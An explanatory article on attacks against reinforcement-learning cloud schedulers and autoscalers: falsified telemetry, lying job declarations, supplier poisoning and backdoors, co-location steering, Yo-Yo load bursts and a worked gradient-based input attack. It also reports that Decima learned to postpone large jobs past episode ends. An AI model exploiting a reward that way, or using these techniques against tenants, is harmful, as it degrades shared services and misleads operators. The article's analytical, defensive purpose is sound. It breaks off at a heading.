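# Security risks of reinforcement-learning schedulers in cloud computing

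## How a learned scheduler works and where an attacker can reach it

A cloud provider runs the programs of many customers, called tenants, on a shared pool of machines. Software called a scheduler decides which job runs on which machine and when. An autoscaler decides how many copies of a service run, or how much processor time and memory each copy gets. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (2020) treats autoscaling and scheduling as linked problems. The first is to acquire the right number and type of machines, and the second is to assign tasks to them. Both are NP-hard, which means in practice that no known method always finds the best answer in reasonable time as the number of jobs grows. Engineers therefore rely on heuristics, which are hand-written rules such as running the shortest job first or adding a copy of a service when its processors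 pass 70% use.

Reinforcement learning is another way to arrive at such a rule. A program makes scheduling decisions, usually in a simulator and more or less at random at first. It receives a score for the results and shifts towards the decisions that scored well. Researchers have worked on such schedulers and autoscalers for over a decade, but Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) observe in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that operators do not use them in production at scale.

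A learned scheduler is vulnerable because it relies on inputs that others supply. Tenants describe their own jobs, monitoring software reports the load, and whoever trains the scheduler chooses the training examples and the reward. Anyone who can alter one of these inputs may be able to change the scheduler's decisions about machines that other tenants pay for.

### One scheduling step

Two jobs arrive together at an idle machine, one needing 10 seconds and the other 1 second. Reinforcement learning describes this situation in standard terms, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies to clouds. The state is the true condition of the cluster, here an idle machine and two waiting jobs with their real lengths. An action is a choice open to the scheduler, here to start the long job, start the short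 job, or wait. The reward is a number returned after the action, higher for better results. The policy is the rule that maps the information the scheduler receives about the cluster to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

The scheduler receives the observation, which may not match the state. In this example, the observation is the two lengths that the tenants declared. Textbooks often assume that the policy has the full state. The difference between observation and state matters for security because an attacker who alters the observation can alter the decision without touching a machine.

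Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 a delay an hour from now counts as much as a delay now.

The scheduler's designers choose the reward, and a common goal is low slowdown. A job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion, divided by the time it would need with no waiting, so the best possible value is 1. Suppose a 10-second job and a 1-second job arrive together. If the long job goes first, its slowdown is 1, the short job's is 11/1 = 11, and the mean is 6. If the short job goes first, its slowdown is 1, the long job's is 11/10 = 1.1, and the mean is 1.05, although the machine does 11 seconds of work in both cases.

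A reward can favour running the short job first without an explicit rule about short jobs. Suppose each unfinished job adds a penalty of 1 divided by its length for every second it stays in the system. While both the ten-second job and the one-second job are there, the penalty is 1/10 + 1/1 = 1.1 per second. Running the long job first gives ten seconds at −1.1 and one second at −1, a total of −12. Running the short job first gives one second at −1.1 and ten seconds at −0.1, a total of −2.1. With no discounting, these totals are the negative sums of the slowdowns, because a job of length T that spends C seconds in the system accumulates a penalty of C × 1/T. A discount factor of 0.9 per second changes the totals to about −7.5 and −1.7, so the short job first is still preferred.

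If the owner of the 10-second job declares that it will take half a second, a policy that has learned to favour short jobs starts it first. The job finishes one second sooner, and its slowdown falls from 1.1 to 1, while the other tenant's slowdown rises from 1 to 11. A hand-written shortest-job-first rule would make the same mistake, but anyone can read that rule and find its weak point. A trained neural network has no line of code that shows which jobs it favours.

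### DeepRM, Decima and the Rossi autoscaler

Three designs from 2016 to 2019 are the most cited of their kind, and researchers still use them in experiments. Their published gains are out of date, since Khilji and colleagues re-evaluated all three in 2026 and found that the advantages depend heavily on the comparator, the non-learning controller that the learned one is measured against. The designs are still useful for understanding what an attacker could exploit.

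Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built DeepRM, which packs jobs onto a cluster with two resources, such as processors and memory. Its inputs are small grids of pixels. One grid per resource shows what the running jobs have booked for the next 20 time steps, and further grids show how much of each resource ten waiting jobs need and for how long. Any other waiting jobs are in a backlog and appear only as a count. The scheduler has eleven actions: start the job in one of the ten slots, or stop for this time step. Time advances only when it picks "stop" or tries a job that does not fit, so it can start several jobs in one step without having to choose among all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of jobs at once. The reward is the one from the example, minus 1 divided by the job's length for each unfinished job in each step. It includes jobs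 in the backlog, so the policy observes only part of the state that determines its reward, even when all tenants are honest.

For training, Mao and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights θ after each batch of simulated runs:

θ ← θ + α Σ ∇ log π(a|s) · (v − b)

Here v is the return that followed action a in one run, b is the average return at the same moment over all runs with the same list of arriving jobs, and α sets the step size. An action becomes more probable if v is above b and less probable if v is below it. DeepRM's training took 1,000 rounds, each with 20 runs on each of 100 job lists. At 80 seconds a round, that is about 22 hours on a 24-core server. The network has 89,451 adjustable numbers.

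On synthetic jobs in a simulator, at a load of 130% of capacity, DeepRM reached an average slowdown of 2.81, compared with 4.89 for shortest-job-first and 4.59 for Tetris*, a hand-written rule that weighs short jobs against tight packing. At 110% load, DeepRM left a job waiting that would have fitted in 23.4% of time steps. It almost always held back long jobs, which kept room for short jobs that had not arrived yet. DeepRM learned to do this in training. Four out of five jobs in this workload were short, so the average slowdown improved, but the long jobs waited longer than under Tetris*. The version trained for slowdown also did worse than Tetris* on average completion time (17.55 against 16.25). Whoever chooses the training score therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, which tenants wait.

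Three years later, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, turned to jobs whose parts depend on one another. A job in Spark, a system for processing large data sets, consists of stages, and a stage cannot start until the stages that feed it have finished. Their scheduler, Decima, chooses which stage to run next and how many executors (worker processes) that stage's job may hold. For each stage, it receives the number of tasks left, their average duration, the number of executors working on the stage, the number available, and whether those available are local to the job. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links between stages, condenses this into one vector per stage, one per job and one for the whole cluster. A second network uses these vectors to score every stage that could run, and a higher-scoring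 stage is more likely to run next.

The scheduler scores every stage using the cluster vector, which summarizes all tenants' jobs, so the description of one tenant's job can affect the ranking of another's.

Decima's reward after each action is minus the elapsed time multiplied by the number of jobs in the system, so having five jobs there for two seconds gives a reward of −10. By Little's law, fewer jobs in a steady queue on average means a shorter average stay, so maximizing this reward reduces average completion time. Mao and colleagues again trained with REINFORCE in a simulator, starting with short sequences of jobs and lengthening them as the policy improved. When every training episode ended at a predictable moment, the policy postponed certain large jobs until after the end, where no penalty applied. In continuous operation, the same behavior left some jobs waiting forever. Ending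 the episodes at random times removed the incentive to postpone them.

In the published experiment, the learned scheduler reduced average completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned heuristics on a 25-machine Spark cluster running database benchmark queries, with up to a twofold improvement under high load. The experiment used real machines, but only a few, and nobody was trying to game the scheduler.

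The third system is an autoscaler for applications that run in containers, which are lightweight packages that hold a program and the files it needs. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) presents the design, which can scale horizontally, by changing the number of containers, or vertically, by changing each container's share of a processor. *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning* (Rossi, 2018) describes the state as three numbers: how many containers run, how busy their processors are, and how large each container's share is. With at most ten containers, and the other two numbers in steps of 10%, there are only about a thousand states, few enough to use a table instead of a neural network. The system has five actions (add or remove a container, raise or lower the share,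 do nothing), or nine in the version that can change both settings at once.

This controller minimises a cost, which is its reward with the sign reversed. The cost is a weighted sum of penalties for exceeding the target response time, using resources and reconfiguring, since changing a container's share makes the application briefly unavailable. In the 2018 simulations, the weights were 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001 respectively, so the response-time penalty dominated. The target response time is a simple service-level objective (SLO), a stated target for how well a service must perform.

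Each entry Q(s, a) in the table estimates the long-run cost of taking action a in state s. Rossi, in *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (2021), gives the update rule for the simplest learning method, Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [c + γ min Q(s′, a′)]

After each step, the controller moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one, which is the cost c of that step plus the discounted value of the lowest estimate among the actions available in the next state s′. The controller usually takes the action with the lowest estimate, but occasionally tries another to keep learning. A model-based variant also estimates which state tends to follow which action, and so learns more from the same experience.

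In the 2018 simulations, the model-based variant violated its 50-millisecond target 1.15% of the time with five actions and 1.60% with nine, compared with 18.52% and 28.12% for Q-learning. In *Self-Management of Containers Deployment in Geo-Distributed Environments*, Rossi (2019) reports two prototype runs with violation rates of 30% and 12%. These results are not encouraging, but the set-ups differ, so the gap can't be attributed solely to leaving the simulator. The figures show that a model speeds up learning, but not that learning beats an ordinary rule. Khilji and colleagues note that the published comparisons were with fixed deployments and other learned variants, and left out the threshold rule that came with the simulator.

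DeepRM and Decima are trained in a simulator before they schedule real jobs. The Rossi autoscaler keeps learning while it runs the service, so its live measurements are also its training data.

### Four attacker positions

*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) defines an attack on a learning system by the attacker's objective, available means and knowledge. It identifies three signals that an attacker can corrupt: the observations, the rewards and the action commands. In a cloud, people differ in which signals they can reach and how much they know about the system. An attacker with the full model can compute which small change to the input changes the decision most. An attacker with partial knowledge, such as the type of algorithm and the goal of training, can build a substitute model and practise on it. An attacker who can only query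 the system has to submit inputs and observe the results.

A tenant who submits jobs has the least access but doesn't need to break in. Tenants control what they declare about their jobs, what the jobs actually do, and how many they send and when. They cannot edit other customers' job descriptions or the monitoring data, although the load from their own jobs does affect the readings. How much a tenant can exploit this depends largely on whether the provider checks declarations. DeepRM's design assumes that the scheduler knows each job's length and resource needs when the job arrives. Decima can take task durations from profiles of earlier runs of the same job, so a tenant might build up a false history by first running a version that does less work. Most tenants could study the scheduler only by submitting jobs and observing the results. Each probe costs money, reveals only the tenant's own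 delay, and is affected by other tenants' changing load. But rough knowledge may be enough, since a tenant who merely suspects that the scheduler favours short jobs can split one long job into many short ones. The most likely motive is faster service, though a tenant could also harm a competitor whose jobs wait in the same queue.

Someone who tampers with telemetry, the measurements of load, queues and machines that the scheduler reads, can change the observation without changing the state. This takes a compromised monitoring program or access to the channel that carries its readings. A crude attack requires almost no knowledge, because nearly any autoscaler, learned or hand-written, will remove capacity from a saturated service if the attacker reports its processor use as 20%. For a subtle attack, the attacker must know where the scheduler's decision changes. In the Rossi table, a false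 reading can drift by several percentage points within one 10% band with no effect, but a shift of a fraction of a point across a boundary puts the controller in a different row. Against a neural network, the attacker would want the full model or a good substitute. Response times are also telemetry, so if the controller learns on live data, false readings enter the cost c and then the table, and the damage can last after the tampering stops. An attacker would naturally aim for general disruption, or for a larger bill for a victim whose service grows for no reason.

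The supplier who trains the model can attack before the operator deploys it. Suppliers choose the simulator, the job lists, the reward and the final weights. They can poison the training by corrupting the data, rewards or environment the policy learns from, and they can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen input pattern occurs. A supplier knows the model completely but knows less about the buyer's cluster. To use a backdoor, someone must also supply the pattern. For instance, an accomplice could rent capacity as an ordinary tenant and submit a job with an odd combination of requests. This attack could serve any of the three aims: priority for the accomplice, harm to a rival or a general breakdown. Acceptance tests on ordinary jobs would give normal results, and a reviewer would learn very little from reading 89,451 weights. An honest supplier can also deliver a poisoned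 model if a third party has corrupted the job logs.

An insider with access to the control plane, the interface through which software starts, stops, resizes and moves workloads, can issue commands directly, replace the model or edit the reward, all without knowing how the network works. The same person could do as much harm in a cloud without machine learning, so this is probably the position where a learned scheduler adds least to the risk. The scheduler may help hide the tampering, though, because an insider can change its behavior by editing two numbers in a configuration file, and it will still be doing exactly what its cost function rewards. Rossi simulated a neural-network version of the autoscaler under different cost weights. With all the weight on response time, it ran 6.63 copies of the service on average and missed the target 1.05% of the time. With all the weight on saving resources,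 it ran 1.58 copies and missed the target 88.51% of the time.

The control plane also limits what the other three can achieve. Khilji and colleagues point out that every scheduling action is a call with fixed preconditions. For example, no controller can remove a copy of a service when none exist, or place a workload on a machine without room for it. An attacker who acts only through the policy must meet these preconditions. But they block only impossible commands, not harmful ones, so the attacker could still remove containers from a busy service one at a time until only one remains.

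Research has covered these positions unevenly. Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that most work on attacking reinforcement learning falsified signal values, and that few studies blocked signals or interfered with action commands. The shortage of demonstrated attacks of the last two kinds may just mean that few people had tried them.

### Attack and accident

A scheduler's bad decision is a security failure if an attacker causes it, and a robustness failure if it results from ordinary conditions, such as late readings or a product launch that doubles demand overnight. Both involve a perturbation, which is a change to the policy's inputs or environment. Khilji and colleagues pair common operating conditions with known classes of attack. They match late or noisy telemetry with falsified observations, an abrupt change of workload with a poisoned training environment, and an SLO reduced to a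 single score with a poisoned reward. They also match competition between neighbouring tenants with hostile agents, but concede that this match is the weakest because ordinary neighbours do not optimise their behaviour against the scheduler.

One weakness can cause both accidental and deliberate failures because the policy maps observations to actions, and its inputs don't include what caused those observations. A reading of 40% leads to the same action whether it is ten seconds out of date or forged. In Decima, for example, the way training episodes ended caused jobs to starve without any attacker involved. If the fault had survived into a shared cluster, a tenant who understood it could plausibly have kept a rival's large job waiting by submitting a steady stream of small ones.

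Accidental and deliberate errors in a scheduler's observations differ in how often they cause harm, because an attacker searches for the harmful ones. Suppose that one observation in a million triggers a disastrous action. At one decision per second, an operator would meet it by chance about every twelve days, but an attacker who can find and reproduce that observation can cause the disaster at will. Stress tests with random noise therefore help estimate the accident rate but reveal little about the damage a deliberate search could do. The remedies also differ. Cryptographic signatures on telemetry stop a forger on the network but do nothing about delay. Training on delayed data may help with delay, but the forger can still falsify the telemetry in other ways. Where the remedies overlap, it is mainly because protection against attacks also covers accidents. A policy that still acts sensibly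 under the worst possible change of a given size will also do so under any accidental change of that size.

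## Production schedulers and the attacks demonstrated on them

Large clouds still use hand-written rules for most known scheduling decisions, and researchers have attacked such rules on commercial services as well as in laboratories. Those attacks are a baseline for evaluating learned schedulers, since a weakness shared by both kinds of scheduler gives an operator no reason to prefer either.

### What large operators run

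Google's Borg assigns jobs to machines throughout the company's data centres. For each waiting job, it rules out machines that lack room for the job or cannot run it, then ranks the rest by score. Engineers wrote these rules. Khilji and colleagues describe Borg as packing tasks by priority. The scheduler in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running containers, also filters machines and then scores them.

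Borg needs a limit on the processor time and memory each job may use. People who set these limits by hand tend to ask for too much, because a job that exceeds its memory limit may crash. Google's Autopilot sets the limits and the number of copies of each job automatically. It uses statistics over a moving window, such as a job's peak use in recent days, and a recommender trained by supervised learning on records of past use. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) reported in *Autopilot* that its jobs left 23% of their allowance unused, compared with 46% for jobs with hand-set limits. Autopilot then managed jobs that accounted for over 48% of the resource use in Google's fleet. Machine learning has therefore influenced capacity at Google for years, but Autopilot learns from records of what jobs needed rather than by trying out scaling actions and collecting rewards.

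Kubernetes comes with an autoscaler of its own, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA), which changes the number of copies of a service. Its basic rule fits on one line:

copies wanted = copies running × measured use ÷ target use, rounded up

With four copies running at 80% processor use and a target of 50%, the rule gives 4 × 80 ÷ 50 = 6.4, which the autoscaler rounds up to seven. By default it repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target, so it changes nothing between 45% and 55%. It can add copies immediately, but when removing them it goes no lower than the highest number the rule has produced in the past five minutes, so that a brief lull does not leave a busy service short of capacity.

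Khilji and colleagues say controllers of this kind are robust and need few resources to run, but object that the rules react only to the present load, plan one step at a time and need retuning by hand for each deployment. Researchers keep trying to develop learned policies because these could in principle do better on all three counts.

### Reinforcement learning in production

Khilji and colleagues classify the main orchestration tasks by the methods used for them in production. They list heuristics for routing, placement and migration, and Autopilot's mixture of rules and supervised learning for scaling. For reinforcement learning in resource allocation, they find only simulation evidence. Papers by operators mostly agree, with at least one exception.

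*A Meta Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Autoscaling in the Cloud* describes an autoscaler trained by reinforcement learning and reports that Alipay, the payment platform of the Chinese company Ant Group, has deployed it online. AntTech's engineering post *Meta Reinforcement Learning Framework for Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud Environments* traces the work to a 2022 conference paper. Ant Group's applications were using less than 10% of their capacity on average, which left a lot of room for savings. One model forecasts traffic, another predicts processor use, and the policy chooses scaling actions that should keep processor use steady. The developers train forecasting and scaling together in a single pipeline.

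Alipay is a large service, so it is too sweeping to say that reinforcement-learning autoscalers are "not used in production at scale." However, the only evidence of this use is a statement by the system's own developers, and the controller, which ran in 2022, may have been switched off since. Alipay is also a less adversarial setting than a public cloud. Ant Group owns the applications, so no tenant has much to gain by manipulating the autoscaler, although outsiders can still send traffic to the applications.

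Learned policies have been harder to introduce for placement, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, shows why. Its data centres run virtual machines (VMs), software computers that share a physical one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards VM Rescheduling Optimization Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* that VMs arrive and leave all day, so the placement algorithm has to answer quickly and reliably, and a bad answer directly affects a user. ByteDance therefore uses best-fit, a rule that puts each new VM on the physical machine where it most reduces fragments, meaning leftover capacity too small to be useful. If one machine has 12 free processor cores and another has 20, only one 16-core VM fits, and the remaining 16 cores are fragments. Moving a 4-core VM from the first machine to the second leaves 16 free cores on each, so two 16-core VMs fit.

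A separate program, the rescheduler, makes such moves, and Ding and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to it. Rescheduling is a more forgiving task because it mostly happens in the early morning, typically moves no more than 2–3% of the VMs, and leaves a VM where it was if a move fails. But VMs keep arriving and leaving while the algorithm computes, and Ding and colleagues found that a plan had to be ready within five seconds to stay competitive. On data from 280 physical machines and 2,089 VMs, a near-optimal solver needed 1.78 minutes to plan 25 moves and 50.55 minutes to plan 50. A greedy heuristic found no further improvement after 25 moves. Their learned rescheduler, VMR2L, came close to the optimal result in seconds. They call it a prototype and evaluated it on recorded data, not live workloads.

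A learned scheduler's gain over a good rule can also be small. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Virtual Machine Scheduling* (2025) compares a learned scheduler with first-fit, which takes the first machine that has room, and with a scheduler labelled "internal". In five test settings, the learned scheduler allocated 4.9 to 6.3 percentage points more processor capacity than first-fit, but only 0.4 to 1.1 points more than the internal scheduler. The internal scheduler earned more income than the learned one in two of the five settings. Even one point is worth money in a large cloud, but an operator has to weigh it against the cost of training, testing and monitoring a neural network.

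*AWARE*, published in 2023, found a large gap between research on learned autoscalers and production systems, and proposed a framework to close it. The framework restricts risky exploration, and in experiments it adapted an autoscaling policy to new workloads 5.5 times faster than an existing method. Because the paper aims to make deployment practical, it supports the view that deployment was uncommon at the time.

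Operators seem more willing to use a learned model to inform a scheduler than to replace it. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a system running in Google's data centres in which a model predicts how long each VM will run and a scheduling algorithm uses the predictions to choose a host. The model gives a range of likely lifetimes and revises it when a prediction turns out wrong. The system reduced stranded processor capacity by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2%. A resource is stranded when a machine cannot use what remains of it because another resource has run out.

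Reinforcement learning can play a similarly limited role. *Learning to Score* (2026) raises concerns about the safety of an end-to-end learned agent in production, and instead uses reinforcement learning to tune the weights of an existing scheduler's scoring functions. If the filter stays outside the learned component, an attacker who corrupts the weights can make the scheduler rank machines poorly but cannot place a job on a machine the filter has ruled out.

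So the claim by Khilji and colleagues looks right for placement and rescheduling, but Alipay is a reason to qualify it for autoscaling. Operators do not publish everything they run, so there may be other deployments.

### Google's readable heuristic for Borg

Google considered a neural policy for Borg and chose readable code instead. It found the code with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automated tests score each version, and the better versions become the starting point for more changes. Google applied it to the function that ranks machines for a waiting job. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the result in full, and it amounts to this:

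score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor request divided by the free processor capacity of the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. A higher score is better. For a job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory, three machines would score as follows:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
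| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The terms m/c and c/m add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when c and m are equal. The rule therefore favours a machine whose free processor and memory capacity are in the same proportion as the job's request. The other two terms favour a machine with a lot of free capacity. The machine with 64 GB ranks last because the job would leave it with 2 cores and 56 GB, and few jobs could use that much memory with so few cores.

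AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic that Borg was already using and tested candidates in a simulator, on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. Google then checked the winning candidate on recent data not used in the search and rolled it out to the whole fleet. The white paper reports that the new heuristic recovers on average 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded, and that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of 14 May 2025, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the heuristic had been in production for over a year. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of the company's infrastructure but gave no newer figure for Borg.

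Google preferred code to deep reinforcement learning for its better performance, interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. The white paper's account of Borg gives no results for the neural alternative, so outsiders cannot check the performance claim. The other reasons are easier to accept because an engineer can use the formula to calculate the score for any job on any machine before the rollout, and can trace a strange decision to one of four terms.

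The function's power is also limited because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found available and able to run the job. For this reason, the white paper calls the resulting decisions effectively correct by construction. "Correct" here means only that the job will fit on the machine. The choice may still be unfair to other tenants, and a tenant could still declare requests that produce a ranking in its favor.

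AlphaEvolve searches automatically, so someone who tampered with its snapshots could in principle distort what it finds. But a reviewer would only have to inspect a one-line formula.

### Steering a job onto a victim's machine

Programs on the same physical machine share hardware, including caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. A program can sometimes infer what another program is doing, and in bad cases recover an encryption key, by measuring how quickly its own requests complete. This kind of leak is called a side channel. To use one, an attacker must first get a program onto the victim's machine, and the scheduler chooses which machine each program runs on.

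Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues showed in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009) that an ordinary customer of Amazon's EC2, which rents out VMs, could influence which machine a VM was placed on. They worked out how EC2's internal network addresses related to machines' locations, then launched VMs where a target was likely to be. For a few dollars, an attacker had a 40% chance of sharing a machine with the target.

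Cloud providers later gave customers virtual private networks, which hid the information that this mapping relied on. Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested Amazon, Google and Microsoft after that change in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*. The old mapping had largely stopped working, but they found other ways to test for co-location. By varying how they launched VMs, they exploited patterns in the providers' placement rules and achieved co-location about ten times as often as they would have under a placement policy designed for security.

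*Repttack*, which Fang, Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2022, is more relevant to learned scheduling because it relies on job descriptions. Many schedulers let users state what kind of machine a job needs. If two jobs state the same needs, the scheduler tends to rank the same machines highly for both, so an attacker who copies a victim's requirements is more likely to share a machine with the victim. In tests on a simulated cluster and a real one, a single ordinary job from the attacker reached a co-location rate of up to 50%, and five jobs together reached up to 80%. Neither cluster was a commercial cloud, however, and a large provider can spread the attacker's and victim's jobs over many more machines.

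Fang and colleagues proposed a mitigation and recommended that schedulers use as little user-supplied information as possible. Providers can't ignore all of it, since a job that needs a graphics processor has to run on a machine that has one.

Other defences change where VMs go. The survey *Secure Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (Saxena, Swain and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that places a user's new VMs first on servers that have hosted that user before. An attacker who keeps launching VMs then tends to land on the same servers and reach fewer new victims. A related scheme favours placing users with others who have already shared a machine with them. Another tries to tell attackers from legitimate customers by clustering their behaviour.

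All of these schemes restrict the scheduler's choice, which may fragment resources further and leave more capacity unusable. The schemes based on history also seem weaker against an attacker with many new accounts. Saxena and colleagues warn that load balancers often put efficiency ahead of security, and the same risk applies to a learned scheduler. If its reward counts only delay or packing, training does not reward it for keeping a suspicious tenant away from a sensitive one.

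### Oscillating load

Someone who rents nothing from the cloud can attack an autoscaler. Anyone who can send requests to a public website can change its load, and the autoscaler then responds as designed to accurate telemetry.

Operators tended to see autoscaling as a partial defence against denial-of-service attacks, because a service flooded with traffic would add capacity and keep working, though its operator would get a larger bill. Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017) showed in *DDoS Attack on Cloud Auto-scaling Mechanisms* that an attacker can both overload the service and raise the bill by sending traffic in periodic bursts, which they called the Yo-Yo attack. Each burst overloads the service until new machines are ready. When the burst ends, the victim pays for mostly idle machines until the autoscaler removes them, and then the next burst arrives. The attack, which they demonstrated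 on Amazon EC2, needs less traffic than a continuous flood and is harder to detect.

The waste comes from the five-minute window in the Kubernetes rule. If a one-minute burst makes the autoscaler go from four copies to ten, the six extra copies stay for about five minutes after the burst, so the victim pays for roughly six minutes of extra capacity in response to one minute of traffic. A shorter window would reduce the waste, but real demand also fluctuates, so the service would be short of copies more often when load returns.

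In *Kubernetes Autoscaling: YoYo Attack Vulnerability and Mitigation*, Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021) tested the attack on Google's cloud and found Kubernetes still vulnerable, even though containers start much faster than VMs. A new container starts quickly if some machine has room for it, but once the machines are full, the cluster has to wait for another VM to start. The paper also presents classifiers that detected the attack accurately in its experiments.

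No patch removes this weakness, because an autoscaler has to respond to sudden load to serve legitimate users. An operator can limit the bill by capping the number of copies, but traffic above the cap then slows the service. Filtering out hostile requests before the autoscaler counts them avoids both the larger bill and the slowdown, if the filter can tell them from legitimate ones.

### Processor time without payment

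The theft-of-service attack exploited a simple error in how Xen accounted for processor time. Xen is a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among VMs, and it has its own small scheduler that decides which VM runs on the processor. Its standard scheduler checked at regular intervals which VM was running and counted the time against that VM. A VM that worked between checks and was idle during them could use the processor without having its time counted.

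Zhou, Goel and colleagues demonstrated the flaw in *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2011). On a laboratory machine, their VM took up to 98% of the processor's time, regardless of its fair share. Amazon EC2's modified version of Xen protected other customers' shares, but a VM could still get more processing than its owner had paid for. The attack cost no more than renting the VM.

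Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw to Amazon, then tested the company's fix. They also showed that Xen could fix the flaw with negligible overhead, for instance by measuring how long each VM actually runs or by making its checks unpredictable.

This scheduler allocates the resources of a single machine, but the same kind of error would also matter in a scheduler that manages a whole cluster, such as Borg or Decima. A learned scheduler that takes job durations from usage records, as Decima can, will use wrong durations if the usage was recorded incorrectly.

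### What learning adds

Replacing a hand-written rule with a learned policy would not remove any of these weaknesses by itself. The new scheduler would still use declared requirements, wait for machines to start and rely on the usage meter. It might handle some attacks better, since an autoscaler trained on repeated bursts could learn to keep a few copies in reserve, so that users notice less. But a patient attacker might be able to train a forecaster like Alipay's, which looks for periodic patterns in past traffic, to predict bursts and prepare for them even on days when none come, and the victim would pay for the preparation. Nobody appears to have shown this on a production system.

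Being able to read the rule helped most in the Xen case, where Zhou and colleagues could identify the step that charged the wrong VM, explain why it failed and predict what a replacement would do. It helps less against co-location and oscillating load, where the weakness is part of a feature that customers want. An operator who understands the rule can still estimate the drawbacks of each setting. With the HPA, for example, anyone can calculate how much extra capacity a one-minute burst will trigger under a five-minute or one-minute window.

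A learned policy can also have weaknesses that no engineer wrote and no reviewer would think to look for, and these are harder to repair. Retraining the network to correct one bad decision may change others, so even a small fix requires broad retesting. An operator could block the known bad input with a hand-written rule in front of the policy, but the policy would still be vulnerable to similar inputs that the rule doesn't cover.

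Attackers can also target a scheduler's training, for example by poisoning the data. Other methods share this risk, because Google's lifetime predictions depend on data and so did the search that produced the Borg heuristic. With reinforcement learning, operators must also protect the reward and the simulated environment.

Reinforcement learning may also have a security advantage over fixed rules. Kubernetes publishes its rules and default settings, and a great many clusters use them, so an attack developed on one cluster may work on others with little change. A policy trained on one operator's workload would behave somewhat differently from the next operator's, so an attacker might have to study each one separately. This hinders widespread attacks that take little effort. It offers less protection to a valuable target, whose attacker can spend weeks studying one scheduler, and none if the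 attacker supplied the model.

The harm from these extra weaknesses depends on what the learned part controls. A policy that chooses the number of copies can leave a service with too few, while one that only ranks feasible machines mostly risks wasting capacity or choosing bad neighbours. ByteDance's limit on migrations would partly contain a compromised rescheduler if a separate program enforced the limit. In the cluster with 2,089 VMs, a cap of 2–3% would let the rescheduler move about 40 to 60 VMs in one run.

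## Experiments that alter what the scheduler observes

In many published attacks on a learned policy's observations, the attacker uses a copy of the policy's network to calculate which small change to its inputs would alter its decision. One of the clearest experiments on a cluster scheduler did not use this calculation.

### A one-step attack

A gradient lists how fast a network's output rises or falls as each input increases. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to adjust the inputs instead. The simplest version takes a single step:

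x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

x is the true observation and x′ is the altered one. L is a number the attacker wants to increase, such as the score of the attacker's own job, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the inputs. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every input moves up or down by the same amount ε. A small ε makes the change harder to notice.

Much of the early work on such attacks used images, where each input is the brightness of one pixel and a slightly altered picture is still valid. Job descriptions are less flexible. Duration is measured in seconds and memory in gigabytes, so changing both by the same ε makes sense only after the scheduler has put them on a common scale. The task count must remain a whole number. A provider can compare a job's declared duration with the real one once it has finished, and a job that requests less memory than it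 needs may crash. An attacker who wants the job to run can therefore use the gradient only as a guide to which changes are worth making.

Suppose a policy has learned to give each waiting job the following score, and starts the job with the highest one:

score = −0.6 × declared duration − 0.4 × declared cores

Job A's owner declares 5 minutes and 2 cores, so A scores −3.8. Job B's owner declares 4 minutes and 3 cores, so B scores −3.6 and goes first. Both entries in the gradient of A's score are negative (−0.6 and −0.4), so the one-step attack lowers both inputs. With ε = 0.5, the attack would change A's declaration to 4.5 minutes and 1.5 cores, but A needs 2 cores to run, so its owner changes only the duration. At 4.5 minutes, A scores −3.5 and goes ahead of B. Any declared duration below about 4.67 minutes would have been enough.

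Under a shortest-job-first rule, A's owner would have to declare less than 4 minutes, so in this example a smaller lie is enough under the learned policy. That result depends on the numbers chosen. If A needed four cores, its owner would have to declare less than 3.33 minutes to beat B under the learned policy, which is a bigger lie than shortest-job-first requires. The example also uses one fixed gradient, whereas a real network's gradient changes with the rest of the queue, so an attacker has to guess which other jobs are waiting or find a change that works for many different queues.

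### Splitting a job to finish sooner

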